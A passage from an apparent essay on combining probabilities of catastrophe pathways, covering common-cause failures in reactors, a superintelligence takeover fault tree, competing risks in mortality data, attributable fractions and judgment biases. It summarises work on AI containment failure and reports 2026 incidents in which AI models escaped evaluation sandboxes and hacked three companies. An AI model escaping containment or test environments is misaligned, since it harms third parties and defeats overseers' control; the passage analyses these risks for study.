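| At least one fails | 1,990 | 1,892 |

The shared cause raises the chance that both pumps fail by a factor of eleven, from 0.01% to about 0.11%. The chance that at least one fails drops slightly, from 1.99% to 1.89%.

Which of these matters depends on what it takes to cause the disaster. If the failure of either pump is enough, the pumps are like alternative routes, and adding 1% and 1% gives an answer that is slightly too high. If both pumps have to fail, they are safeguards, and multiplying 1% by 1% gives an answer that is far too low. A third pump makes the second error worse. Independence would put the loss of all three at one in a million, but with the same beta it stays at about one in a thousand, since the shared cause stops the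 third pump as well. (The model exaggerates here if some shared causes stop only two of the three. Later versions, such as the alpha-factor model, have a separate fraction for each number of components lost.)

A breakdown of catastrophe into routes usually contains both structures, because there are several routes and each has safeguards. A forecaster can therefore make both errors in one estimate. For example, if two routes are each blocked by two safeguards, and every safeguard has a 10% chance of failing, multiplying along each route gives 1% and adding the routes gives 2%.

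Now suppose about half of each safeguard's 10% chance of failure comes from a single condition, such as a collapse of government oversight, which has a 5% chance and disables all four safeguards. The chance of each route rises to 5.3%. A forecaster who accounts for this but still adds the routes gets 10.5%. The right total is 5.5%, because the collapse opens both routes at once, so adding them counts it twice. The original 2% was too low by a factor of nearly three, and 10.5% is too high by a factor of nearly two. The two errors push the estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

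### The Reactor Safety Study and the Browns Ferry fire

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) in October 1975. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, analyzed two American plants and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The breakdown by cause was arguably more useful than the total. The team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error mattered more than the rupture of the largest pipes, which regulators had concentrated on.

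Rasmussen's team knew that redundant equipment could fail together, but had little data on how often it did. Where they suspected a link and couldn't measure it, they calculated the probability of joint failure under complete independence and under complete dependence, then took the geometric mean. For the pumps above, those probabilities are 0.01% and 1%, and the geometric mean is 0.1%. That happens to be close to the beta-factor answer, but it uses only the pumps' individual failure rates. The rule would give the same answer for two pumps that shared a room, a manufacturer and a repair crew as for two that shared almost nothing.

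A real failure with a shared cause occurred before the final report was published. On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and the flame ignited the foam around them. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged some 1,600 cables, including those of systems that were meant to back each other up. Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling systems. Operators kept the core covered with water by using pumps meant for other purposes.

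Those cooling systems were separate machines, but their cables ran through the same space. Anyone who multiplied the systems' failure rates would have concluded that losing all of them was practically impossible. Rasmussen's team had not modeled fires in detail, but the final report added a rough estimate that a fire like this one contributed about a fifth as much to the risk of a core melt as all other causes combined.

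In 1978 a group under the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the NRC. The group approved of fault trees and event trees and wanted the NRC to use them more. It could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the stated margins of error were much too narrow because of thin data, doubtful statistical procedures and the inability to quantify common-cause failures. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later a stuck valve and a series of operator errors led to a partial core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had emphasized this general kind of accident, which begins with a small leak and grows through human error.

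The Lewis group judged that the way the risk was split into pathways was sound and helped people understand reactors, but that the total was much less certain than it looked, largely because nobody knew how strongly the failures were linked. The same judgment seems right for other fields.

### Measuring the shared fraction

The NRC has since collected reports of component failures from American plants and identified those in which several components failed from one cause. Its 1998 guidelines include a generic estimate, pooled from those records, that about 5% of failure events in a pair of redundant components disable both. Later estimates have mostly been lower, and the fraction varies with the type of equipment.

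Beta is a fraction of *component failures*, not of *events*. Out of 100 failure events, 95 would involve one component and 5 would involve two. That makes 105 failed components, 10 of which failed in a shared event, so beta is close to 10%. The one tenth in the pump example is therefore an ordinary figure for carefully maintained equipment in an industry that deliberately separates its backups. I don't expect the safeguards against a global catastrophe to be more independent than that, since they often depend on the same governments, companies and experts. This is a judgment, and no database of failures exists that could confirm it.

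### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi station in Japan off from the electricity grid. The emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site and left only one of its thirteen generators able to supply power. The cores of units 1, 2 and 3 melted over the following days.

The usual practice at the time was to assess one reactor at a time, ignoring the neighboring units. If each of three reactors had an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt in a given year, all three would melt in the same year about once in 8 trillion years. That calculation doesn't apply when one wave hits all three, because their failures are no longer independent. The wave also shows a limit of the beta factor, which engineers estimate from worn parts and maintenance errors and which therefore doesn't account for a flood missing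 from their records. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, uses tsunamis that damage nuclear stations as an example of natural and technological hazards interacting, and quotes an earlier review's point that analyses of several hazards are "not just the sum" of analyses of each.

### What operating experience can test

Failure records can test the lower levels of a fault tree, but a shared cause is hard to detect in a small sample. If a plant tests its pair of pumps 1,000 times, the expected number of joint failures is 0.1 if the pumps are independent and 1.1 with the shared cause. The chance of seeing none is 90% with independent pumps and 34% with the shared cause, so a clean record is only weak evidence of independence. If a hundred plants with similar pumps each ran 1,000 tests, they would have about 10 joint failures in total with independent pumps and about 108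 with the shared cause, a difference large enough to tell the two cases apart.

The probability at the top of the tree is much harder to test. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Leaving aside partial melts in some early designs, five reactors had suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. That is one damaged reactor in about 2,900 reactor-years, or one accident in about 4,800, counting Fukushima once because its three reactors failed from a single cause. At the Reactor Safety Study's rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect 0.7 accidents over the same period, with about a 4% chance of three or more.

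This is a reason not to apply the study's figure to the whole world, but it is a poor test of the study itself, because Rasmussen's team analyzed two American plants and the Chernobyl reactor had a very different design. No single plant will ever run for the tens of thousands of years that a direct test would need.

Forecasters of existential catastrophe can't test the probability at the top of their fault trees, and they often lack records for the events at the bottom too. In the research on risky influenza experiments mentioned earlier, Beard and colleagues found two estimates from the same two-step model that differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Using the same steps evidently does little to make people agree on the probability.

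### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, carried the method over to AI at a time when the subject was almost entirely theoretical. Their top event is a global catastrophe that follows when an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and takes control. Six conditions stand under AND gates, and all of them must hold:

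- superintelligence is possible by this route;
- humans build a "seed" AI that can start the process;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

These conditions branch into alternatives under OR gates. For example, the seed AI could be a new design or an emulation of a human brain. Barrett and Baum add an "other" node for the remaining possibilities.

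Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on the tree because they considered the inputs too uncertain. Anyone who adds them has to account for dependence between events, and the paper contains several instances. Barrett and Baum point out that building the seed AI earlier might make its takeoff slower and therefore easier to contain, but would leave less time to work out how to make its goals safe. The date therefore affects two of the six conditions in opposite directions. They also draw arrows from possible interventions to the events that each could influence. Review boards for risky research have arrows to every type of seed AI and to the possibility that a project uses no containment at all. If the boards proved ineffective, both "humans build a seed AI" and "containment fails" would become more likely. These conditions are under the same AND gate, so multiplying their unconditional probabilities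 would understate the probability of catastrophe.

Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to use in some places. Their tree lists four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to correction. If any one of these is enough for safety, all four must fail before the AI is unsafe, which calls for an AND gate. If safety requires all four, a single failure makes the AI unsafe, which calls for an OR gate. They drew the gate as "AND/OR?" and suggested giving a probability to each possibility.

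If four safeguards each have an independent 10% chance of failing, an AND gate, which requires all four to fail, gives 0.01%, and an OR gate, which requires only one to fail, gives 34.4%. If the four always fail together, both gates give 10%. Because a strong enough shared cause removes the difference between the gates, a forecaster who is unsure which one applies should ask about shared causes before trying to settle that question.

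### Risk assessment for current AI systems

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the method in 2025 for general-purpose AI systems. They see two main obstacles. Engineers can break a power grid down into generators and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can do this with a neural network. An AI system can also fail in ways its assessors did not anticipate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly states that the classical method assumes people can specify most failure modes in advance.

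In their framework, assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact, and write scenarios that lead from each to some harm. They score each scenario for severity, on six levels, and for likelihood, in bands that mostly span a factor of ten. For a scenario with several steps, they multiply conditional probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does. This accounts for dependence within a route, provided the assessors condition each step on the ones before. The wide bands reflect how little anyone knows, but the uncertainty compounds when the steps are multiplied. The product of three probabilities, each with a range spanning a factor of ten, has a range spanning a factor of a thousand.

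Unlike the reactor engineers, Wisakanto and colleagues let the categories overlap on purpose, so that assessors are less likely to miss something, and they don't add the results across routes. A table converts each scenario's severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the summary gives the highest level in each group and overall.

Taking the maximum avoids double counting, but it ignores how risks accumulate across scenarios. Ten independent scenarios of equal severity with a 5% chance each have a 40% chance of producing at least one such harm, yet the maximum is the same as for one of them alone. The overall level is therefore something like the lower Fréchet bound from the previous section, the probability of the single most likely route. A separate table shows how many scenarios fall into each combination of severity and likelihood, so a reader can still see the risks accumulating.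 The framework suits its purpose of flagging a system's worst dangers, but its overall level is not a total probability.

Wisakanto and colleagues only partly address dependence between routes. They let assessors consider pairs of features and write new scenarios for combinations that are more dangerous than either feature alone. Their checklist of mechanisms includes correlation, as when many hospitals adopt similar models and all acquire the same bias. They leave modeling correlated failures across several AI systems to future work, and suggest Bayesian networks for overlapping routes. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of events connected by arrows, in which each event has a probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it.

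Such networks can represent a shared cause directly, but they need many numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that the tables behind each event can grow exponentially, and that experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated entries. Even the number of pairs to consider rises from 10 for a model with five parameters to 45 for one with ten. Most current models of AI risk avoid this work by treating their parameters as independent, an assumption the paper calls "rarely justified". This looks like the weakest part of what AI risk modeling has taken from fifty years of experience with reactors, because modelers have adopted fault trees more readily than the practice of looking for causes that the branches share.

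News reports from September 2026 describe a small example of failures with a shared cause. Google disclosed that in May, during an evaluation of its cybersecurity skills, one of its Gemini models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of three companies. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* attributes all of them to a misconfigured environment at Irregular, an outside firm that was testing models for all four developers. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes a statement from Irregular calling Google's case "the same issue" that others had already reported. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers in late July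 and that they went public separately.

According to Irregular, a firm with a stake in the matter, a single fault reached four developers because they had hired the same evaluator. Someone reading the disclosures as they came out could easily have counted four independent failures. The fault was not enough to cause the failures by itself, since the models also had to find the opening and use it. Even so, sharing an evaluator can greatly change the probability. With a 5% chance of such a fault in each developer's test environment, all four would have it about once in 160,000 cases if the faults were independent, but once in 20 if the developers all relied on the same environment.

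## Mortality statistics: competing causes and shares that exceed 100%

Medical researchers also find it hard to divide a total among causes, even though they can record the time and cause of death for thousands of patients, while engineers have only a handful of reactor accidents to study. A person who dies of one cause can no longer die of another, so separate estimates for each cause may not add up to the overall death rate. Many deaths also happen only because several causes act together, and if researchers count each death under every cause that contributed to it, the shares can sum to far more than 100%.

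### When one death prevents another

Statisticians call causes *competing risks* when one can prevent another from happening. Suppose a study follows 100 people for two years. In the first year, 20 die of heart disease and nobody dies of cancer. In the second year, 20 of the remaining 80 die of cancer. By the end, 40 people have died, 20 from each cause.

The *Kaplan-Meier method*, the standard tool for estimating survival, can give a different answer for cancer. At each point in time, it calculates the share of people still under observation who survive, and it multiplies these shares together. When patients drop out of a study, for instance because they move away, statisticians *censor* them, which means counting them only until that day. A researcher interested only in cancer may censor people who die of heart disease in the same way. The estimated risk of dying of cancer, 1 minus the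 Kaplan-Meier survival figure, is then 20 out of 80, or 25%. The risk for heart disease is 20%, so the two sum to 45%, although only 40 of the 100 people died.

The surplus comes from treating the dead as if they had moved away. If 20 people had moved away, we would expect a quarter of them, or 5, to die of cancer elsewhere in the second year, but the 20 who died of heart disease can't die of cancer.

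The *cumulative incidence* can be added across causes. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* defines it as the probability of experiencing one event by a given time without having experienced a competing one. Here it is 20% for each cause.

### Two constant hazards over 20 years

When deaths can happen at any time, the calculation starts from the *cause-specific hazard*, the rate at which people die of one cause at a given moment among those still alive. *Competing risks and the clinical community* likens these hazards to momentary forces that pull a patient out of the initial state and into one outcome or another. The cumulative incidence of cause k by time t follows from them:

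incidence of k = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) hₖ(u) du

Here hₖ(u) is the hazard of cause k at time u, and S(u) is the probability of having survived *every* cause until then. Each short interval adds the fraction of people still alive multiplied by the rate at which k kills them. Since S(u) excludes everyone who has died of any cause, no death counts twice, and the incidences of all the causes sum to the total probability of death.

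If two causes of death have constant hazards of 2% and 3% a year, their combined hazard is 5% a year. The chance of surviving 20 years is then e^(−0.05 × 20), or 36.8%, and the total risk of death is 63.2%. The first cause accounts for two fifths of the deaths and the second for three fifths, so their cumulative incidences are 25.3% and 37.9%. A Kaplan-Meier analysis that censored deaths from the other cause would instead approach 1 − e^(−0.4) = 33.0% and 1 − e^(−0.6) = 45.1% in a large sample.

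| Over 20 years | 2% a year | 3% a year | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus Kaplan-Meier | 33.0% | 45.1% | 78.1% |
| Cumulative incidence | 25.3% | 37.9% | 63.2% |
| Fall in the total if the cause disappears | 18.1% | 30.2% | 48.3% |

The last row assumes that removing one cause leaves the other's hazard unchanged. The three rows correspond to the three meanings of "the risk from X" (occurrence, attribution and removal effect), and again only the middle row adds up to the total. Adding the Kaplan-Meier risks gives the wrong total, but multiplying the corresponding survival chances, 67.0% and 54.9%, gives the correct overall survival chance of 36.8%.

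The effect of removing a cause also depends heavily on the length of the period. Over one year, eliminating the first cause would prevent about two fifths of all deaths. Over 100 years, 99.3% of people would die, and eliminating the first cause would lower this only to 95.0%, because nearly all the people it would have killed would die of the second cause instead. The first cause's share of the cumulative incidence is two fifths however long the period is. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, a guide to statistical software, shows the same decline in simulated patient data. Without high blood pressure, 39.7% of the events in the first year would not have happened by the end of that period, but the figure for the first nine years is only 17.6%. Forecasters who agree on every yearly hazard may therefore disagree about how much removing a hazard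 would help, because one forecaster is thinking about 2035 and the other about 2100.

### Dialysis patients in Lille

Beuscart, Pagniez and colleagues (2012), in *Overestimation of the probability of death on peritoneal dialysis*, measured the gap in 383 patients at a French hospital. All had started peritoneal dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure that filters the blood through the lining of the abdomen. The treatment could end with death, a transfer to hemodialysis (in which a machine filters the blood), or a transplant.

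| By five years | 1 minus Kaplan-Meier | Cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|
| Died on the treatment | 50% | 30% |
| Transferred to hemodialysis | 59% | 32% |
| Received a transplant | 39% | 26% |
| Still on the treatment | 12% | 12% |
| Sum | 160% | 100% |

By then, 107 of the patients (27.9%) had died on the treatment. The incidence of 30% is slightly higher because it allows for 39 patients whose follow-up ended early. The Kaplan-Meier figure of 50% is far too high to describe what happened to these patients.

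Some researchers have defended such figures by interpreting 1 minus Kaplan-Meier as the probability of an event in an ideal world where the competing events don't exist, according to *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*. Under this interpretation, 50% would be the risk of death if nobody could transfer or receive a transplant. The interpretation is correct only if the patients who left had the same risk of death as those who stayed.

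The three Kaplan-Meier survival figures multiply to 12.5% (50% × 41% × 61%), almost exactly the share of patients still on the treatment. This agreement is not evidence that the outcomes are independent, because each departure lowers one of the three survival curves and the overall curve by the same factor, whether or not the outcomes are related.

Beuscart and colleagues tested the assumption by simulation, since for ethical reasons nobody has run a trial that withholds transplants from one group. They created two virtual hospitals whose patients had identical survival times, and made transplants available in only one. About 38% of that hospital's patients joined the waiting list, mostly the younger and healthier ones. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the risk of death was nevertheless higher there, because the healthier patients left and the estimate then relied on the sicker ones who remained.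 When half of the patients were on the waiting list, the gap between the hospitals reached 18 percentage points at ten years.

Cumulative incidence doesn't measure the ideal-world risk either. In the same simulation it was *lower* at the hospital with transplants, because patients who received one could no longer die on dialysis. It correctly describes what happened at that hospital, but not the risk patients would have faced without transplants.

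No amount of data on first events can fill this gap. In the study of 100 people, the cancer risk without heart disease depends on what would have happened to the 20 who died of heart disease. If they were typical, 5 of them would have died of cancer in the second year, for a total cancer risk of 25%. If they were unusually frail, all 20 might have, for a risk of 40%. If they were unusually resistant to cancer, none would have, for a risk of 20%. The study's records would be identical in all three cases. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* accordingly calls the independence assumption untestable.

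For pathways to catastrophe, the bias probably runs in the opposite direction from that in the dialysis simulation. Transplants remove the patients with the best prospects, whereas nuclear war is most likely in futures where international cooperation has already collapsed, which are also the futures most exposed to an engineered pandemic. If the war were prevented, those futures would still have an above-average risk of pandemic, so the overall pandemic risk would be higher than a forecaster would calculate from the futures in which no war occurs.

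### Diseases that need two causes

The *attributable fraction* of a cause is the share of cases that would not occur without it. It equals the removal effect divided by the total:

attributable fraction = (risk now − risk without the cause) / risk now

In the earlier example of a pandemic and a war, removing either one lowers the total probability from 36% to 20%, so each has an attributable fraction of 16/36, or 44%. The two fractions sum to 89%, but in medicine such sums are often above 100%.

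The usual explanation relies on a model that the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a *sufficient cause* as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, the medical counterpart of a minimal cut set in a fault tree. Each condition in the set is a *component cause*, and a disease can have several sufficient causes that share some components.

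Suppose a disease occurs when, and only when, two factors are both present. Removing either factor prevents every case, so each has an attributable fraction of 100% and the two sum to 200%. Phenylketonuria comes close to this. It is an inherited condition that can cause brain damage in people who eat an ordinary diet, but a special diet prevents the damage. The damage can therefore be attributed entirely to genes and also entirely to diet.

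Rothman and Greenland also give the example of yellow shanks, a trait that chickens develop only if they have a certain set of genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, concludes that the cause is diet. Each farmer has identified the cause that varied on their farm. Rothman and Greenland hold that no share of the causation can reasonably be assigned to either genes or diet.

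Most diseases have a mixture of sufficient causes. Rothman and Greenland work through hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year:

| | Doesn't drink | Drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

If the differences are causal, then among people who do both, removing smoking would lower the rate from 12 to 3 and prevent 75% of cases. Removing alcohol would lower it from 12 to 4 and prevent 67%, so the two fractions sum to 142%. Removing both would lower the rate to 1 and prevent 11 of the 12 cases, or 92%. Of these 11, alcohol would cause 2 without smoking, smoking would cause 3 without alcohol, and 6 occur only when people do both. Removing either one prevents those 6, so adding the fractions counts them twice.

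This division into 2, 3 and 6 assumes that neither habit would have caused any case that the other would also have caused by itself. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, show why rates can't confirm that, using an imagined group of two people. In one version, either exposure alone makes the first person ill, while the second becomes ill only from both together. In the other, each person is sensitive to a different exposure and the combination has no special effect. In both versions, either exposure alone makes one person ill, and the two together make both people ill. Population data can therefore show how many cases removing an exposure would prevent without showing how the causes worked in any individual.

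Since a disease can have any number of component causes, the sum of attributable fractions has no upper limit. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was due to workplace exposures. Critics replied that much less than 40% remained once the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on were subtracted. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious because a case due to smoking can also be due to asbestos. The estimate may still have been too high, but subtraction couldn't show it. Likewise, a forecaster who thinks that preventing war would remove 60% of the total risk of catastrophe and that preventing pandemics would remove 50% hasn't made an arithmetical error, and can't conclude that nothing is left for AI.

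In real data, the shares can add up to far more than 100%. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* (Plass, Hilderink and colleagues, 2022) lists the share of healthy life lost to ischemic heart disease in the European Union in 2019 that is attributed to each risk factor. Diet and high blood pressure account for 56% each, and high LDL cholesterol for 48%. With eight other factors included, the total is 269%. The total for lung cancer is 125%, including 73% for tobacco.

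### Ways to make the shares add up

The simplest remedy is to replace the separate shares with a *joint attributable fraction*, the share of cases that removing all the listed causes would prevent. It has a clear meaning and can't exceed 100%, but it doesn't show how much each cause contributes. In the smoking and drinking example, it is 92%.

Estimating a joint fraction also requires assumptions. Researchers often calculate it from the single fractions with the formula

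joint fraction = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

which has the same form as the formula for independent routes. Applied to the European figures, it gives about 97% for ischemic heart disease and 85% for lung cancer. For the smokers who drink, it gives exactly the right answer, 1 − 0.25 × 0.33 = 92%, because in that table the effects multiply: smoking quadruples the rate whether or not people drink. If the effects added instead, the rate for people who do both would be 6 rather than 12. The single fractions would be 50% and 33%, and the true joint fraction would be their sum, 83%, while the formula would give 67%. Anyone who uses the formula is therefore making a claim about how the causes interact.

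The formula can also go wrong when the same people tend to have several risk factors. Plass and colleagues report that smoking and drinking occur together almost twice as often as they would by chance. *Incident type 2 diabetes attributable to suboptimal diet in 184 countries* uses the formula and acknowledges that correlated dietary habits could lead to an overestimate. One factor may also act through another. The Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates the harm from diseases and risk factors worldwide, assumes that drinking too little milk does harm only by reducing calcium intake. It therefore adjusts the formula so that the joint fraction for low milk and low calcium equals the fraction for low calcium alone.

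A second remedy still gives each cause its own share, but removes the causes in a stated order and credits each with the additional cases its removal prevents. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, show that these shares sum to the joint fraction in any order, although the shares themselves depend on the order. Removing smoking first prevents 9 of the 12 cases, and removing alcohol next prevents 2 more. If alcohol is removed first, it is credited with 8 cases and smoking with 3.

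| Share of cases among smokers who drink | Smoking | Alcohol | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each removed alone | 75% | 67% | 142% |
| Smoking removed first | 75% | 17% | 92% |
| Alcohol removed first | 25% | 67% | 92% |
| Average of the two orders | 50% | 42% | 92% |

A fixed order makes sense when it reflects real circumstances, such as when a government has already decided to tackle smoking and wants to know what a campaign against alcohol would add. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) bases the order on a sequence of effects. Without such a reason, whoever chooses the order also chooses which cause looks important. When the causes need each other, as here, a cause gets a larger share if it is removed early. When each is enough by itself, as in the pandemic and war example, a cause gets a larger share if it is removed later.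 Removing the pandemic first lowers the total by 16 points, and removing the war next lowers it by the remaining 20.

The third remedy, in the last row of the table, is to average over all possible orders. The result is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation within a group. For the pandemic and the war it gives 18 points each, the same as splitting the overlap evenly. *Global Disease Burden Attributable to Ambient Air Pollution* uses the Shapley value to divide the change in deaths from air pollution between 1990 and 2020 among population growth, aging, baseline mortality and pollution levels.

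Ferguson and colleagues applied the averaging method to ten risk factors for stroke, with data from a study of patients in 32 countries. The shares summed to a joint fraction of 88.6%, with high blood pressure at 23.0% and physical inactivity at 19.5%. Ten factors have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the team drew 10,000 at random. They also had to assume a diagram of which factors influence which. When they left out the indirect effects of inactivity, such as its effect on blood pressure, its share fell to 16.5% although the total stayed the same. Analysts who use the same data and averaging rule can therefore agree on the total but assign different shares if they treat indirect effects differently.

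A Shapley share also depends on how finely one divides the causes. If a disease requires a gene and a diet, each gets 50%. If a researcher then learns that the disease requires two genes and lists them separately, each of the three causes gets 33%, so the share for diet falls even though diet matters as much as before. A forecaster who divides "AI" into three entries and leaves "pandemic" as one could change the shares in the same way.

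More importantly, the average does not measure the share of cases that removing a cause would prevent. Smoking's share is 50%, but if everyone in the group stopped smoking and continued to drink, 75% of the cases would disappear. The guide to statistical software mentioned above calls average fractions the most convincing way to divide a joint fraction, which is reasonable if one needs to divide it. But Rothman and Greenland's objection still applies, because the 50% depends on a convention about fairness as well as on the biology.

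One can also leave the shared cases undivided. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* gives each class of sufficient cause its own share, so the shares sum to 100%. For the smokers who drink, the shares would be 8% for neither habit, 17% for alcohol alone, 25% for smoking alone and 50% for the combination, if no case had a redundant cause. This seems the most informative option for two or three causes, but ten causes would produce up to 1,024 classes.

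### A catastrophe that can happen only once

Human extinction fits the competing-risks model well because extinction by one route prevents extinction by any other. A forecaster who can state a yearly hazard for each route can use the same formulas, with degrees of belief in place of frequencies, and the resulting incidences will add up to the total. Other existential catastrophes fit less well because they can leave survivors. After a permanent collapse in 2050, for example, a pandemic could still kill the survivors in 2070. The method still works if the forecaster counts only the first event that qualifies as the catastrophe.

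The forecaster has no record of past cases. Beuscart and colleagues could estimate their hazards from 307 patients who died, transferred or received a transplant within five years. The only comparable evidence for humanity is one world that has survived so far, and survival provides information only about the *sum* of the hazards. Yearly hazards of 2% and 3% give a 36.8% chance of 20 years without a catastrophe, and so do hazards of 4% and 1%. Survival is only weak evidence about the sum, too. If the combined hazard were 1% a year instead of 5%, the chance of 20 safe years would be 82%, only about twice as high.

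Competing-risks data also depend on someone recording the time and cause of the first event, and nobody could do that after an extinction. Even a perfect record might not settle the matter, as the earlier case of a war followed by a virus shows. Doctors face a milder version of this problem. Beuscart and colleagues counted only deaths during peritoneal dialysis, whereas other studies also include deaths after a transfer to hemodialysis, and this choice changes which events compete.

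The effect of removing one cause is even harder to estimate without data. Epidemiologists can compare drinkers who smoke with drinkers who don't, but researchers studying catastrophic risk can't compare our world with one that has no nuclear weapons.

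## Experiments on how people judge parts and wholes

Without records of past catastrophes, people have to estimate the probability of each pathway by judgment. Since the 1970s psychologists have studied such judgments by asking people for the probabilities of an event and its parts, mostly in cases where the parts can't overlap. Even then, the probabilities people give for the parts often don't sum to the one they give for the whole, and the size and direction of the error depend on how the question describes the parts.

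### A car that fails to start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when a list of causes is incomplete. They drew a fault tree for a car that fails to start, using a diagram with which engineers trace a failure to its possible causes. The full tree had seven main branches: a weak battery, a defective starting system, a defective fuel system, a defective ignition system, other engine trouble, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 such failures and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

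One group of students saw the full tree and put about 8 of the 100 cases under "all other problems". They put another 39 under the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. A second group saw a tree without those three branches. The cases from the missing branches belonged under "all other problems", so the second group should have put about 47 cases there. They put 14 there and spread the rest over the branches they could see.

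Experienced garage mechanics made the same mistake, though to a lesser degree. With three branches missing, their figure for "all other problems" rose only about half as far as it should have. The task required both groups' figures to add up to 100, so checking the sum would not have revealed the mistake. The same error can affect the residual in a breakdown of catastrophe. A forecaster who reserves 1% for "everything else" may have chosen that figure while looking at a list that omits several important routes.

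The researchers also found that adding detail within the tree's branches changed the estimates little, but splitting one branch into two raised the total number of cases people assigned to it.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, distinguish three explanations for the missing cases. The first is availability, meaning that people may not think of causes they don't see. The second is ambiguity, meaning that they may stretch a remaining branch to cover a missing cause, for instance by counting a bad ignition switch as a battery problem. The third is credibility, meaning that they may trust whoever drew the tree to have listed everything important. Clearer definitions would help people who stretch the branches, but would do little for a forecaster who has never thought of the missing pathway.

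### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore receive different probabilities. Each description A brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, its support s(A). When exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is its share of the combined support:

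judged P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

*Unpacking* means replacing a general description with a list of its specific forms. It can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make familiar ones more prominent. Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997), in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring*, found that people gave a higher probability to "death from homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" than to "death from homicide", although every homicide is one or the other. Their version of the theory also says that support rises again when people judge the two forms separately:

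s(homicide) ≤ s(by an acquaintance or by a stranger) ≤ s(by an acquaintance) + s(by a stranger)

Psychologists call judgments *subadditive* when the whole gets less than the sum of its parts, and *superadditive* when it gets more.

The theory explains how the judged probabilities of mutually exclusive options can sum to well over 100%. Suppose that exactly one of four options is true and that the evidence for each is equally strong. Someone who judges the first option weighs it against "not the first", which lumps the other three together. If lumping them together halves their combined support from 3 units to 1.5, the first option's judged probability is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. The same is true of each of the others, so the four judgments sum to 160%. With ten options, they would sum to about 182%. With two options, there is nothing to lump together, and the sum is 100%.

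Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, point out that when people judge one specific option against another, the probabilities they give the two options usually sum to about 100%. The sum exceeds 100% when the alternatives are lumped together, as when someone judges one Oscar nominee's chances against "any other film". This difference helps rule out a simpler explanation for the excess, that people favor whatever option a question mentions.

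Koehler, Brenner and Tversky tested the prediction on 115 Stanford students and staff in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (1997). Participants read about fictional college students who each majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. They learned one course each student had taken, then judged the probability of each major. They were told explicitly that a 35% chance of one major meant a 65% chance of some other major, but only 7 of the 115 gave probabilities that summed to 100% or less.

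The sums were also higher for statistics and Western civilization, which are typical courses for social scientists, than for French literature and modern physics. A statistics course fits all four majors, so participants raised the probability of all four, even though the probabilities can't all correctly rise if exactly one major is true. In another of the paper's experiments, with five murder suspects, evidence that made every suspect look guiltier raised the sum of the probabilities of guilt.

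A forecaster who reads alarming books about AI, pandemics and nuclear war in the same month may react similarly. The books may be good reasons to raise the total probability of catastrophe, which isn't fixed at 100%, but the estimates for the separate pathways could easily rise together by more than the total does. Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities may help, since *Support Theory* reports that subadditivity is weaker for judgments of frequency.

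### Search planners and doctors

Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, tested 32 people who make such judgments as part of their work. They had helped plan an average of 26 searches for missing people. They are trained to divide a search area into segments and assign a probability to each segment and to "the rest of the world" outside the area.

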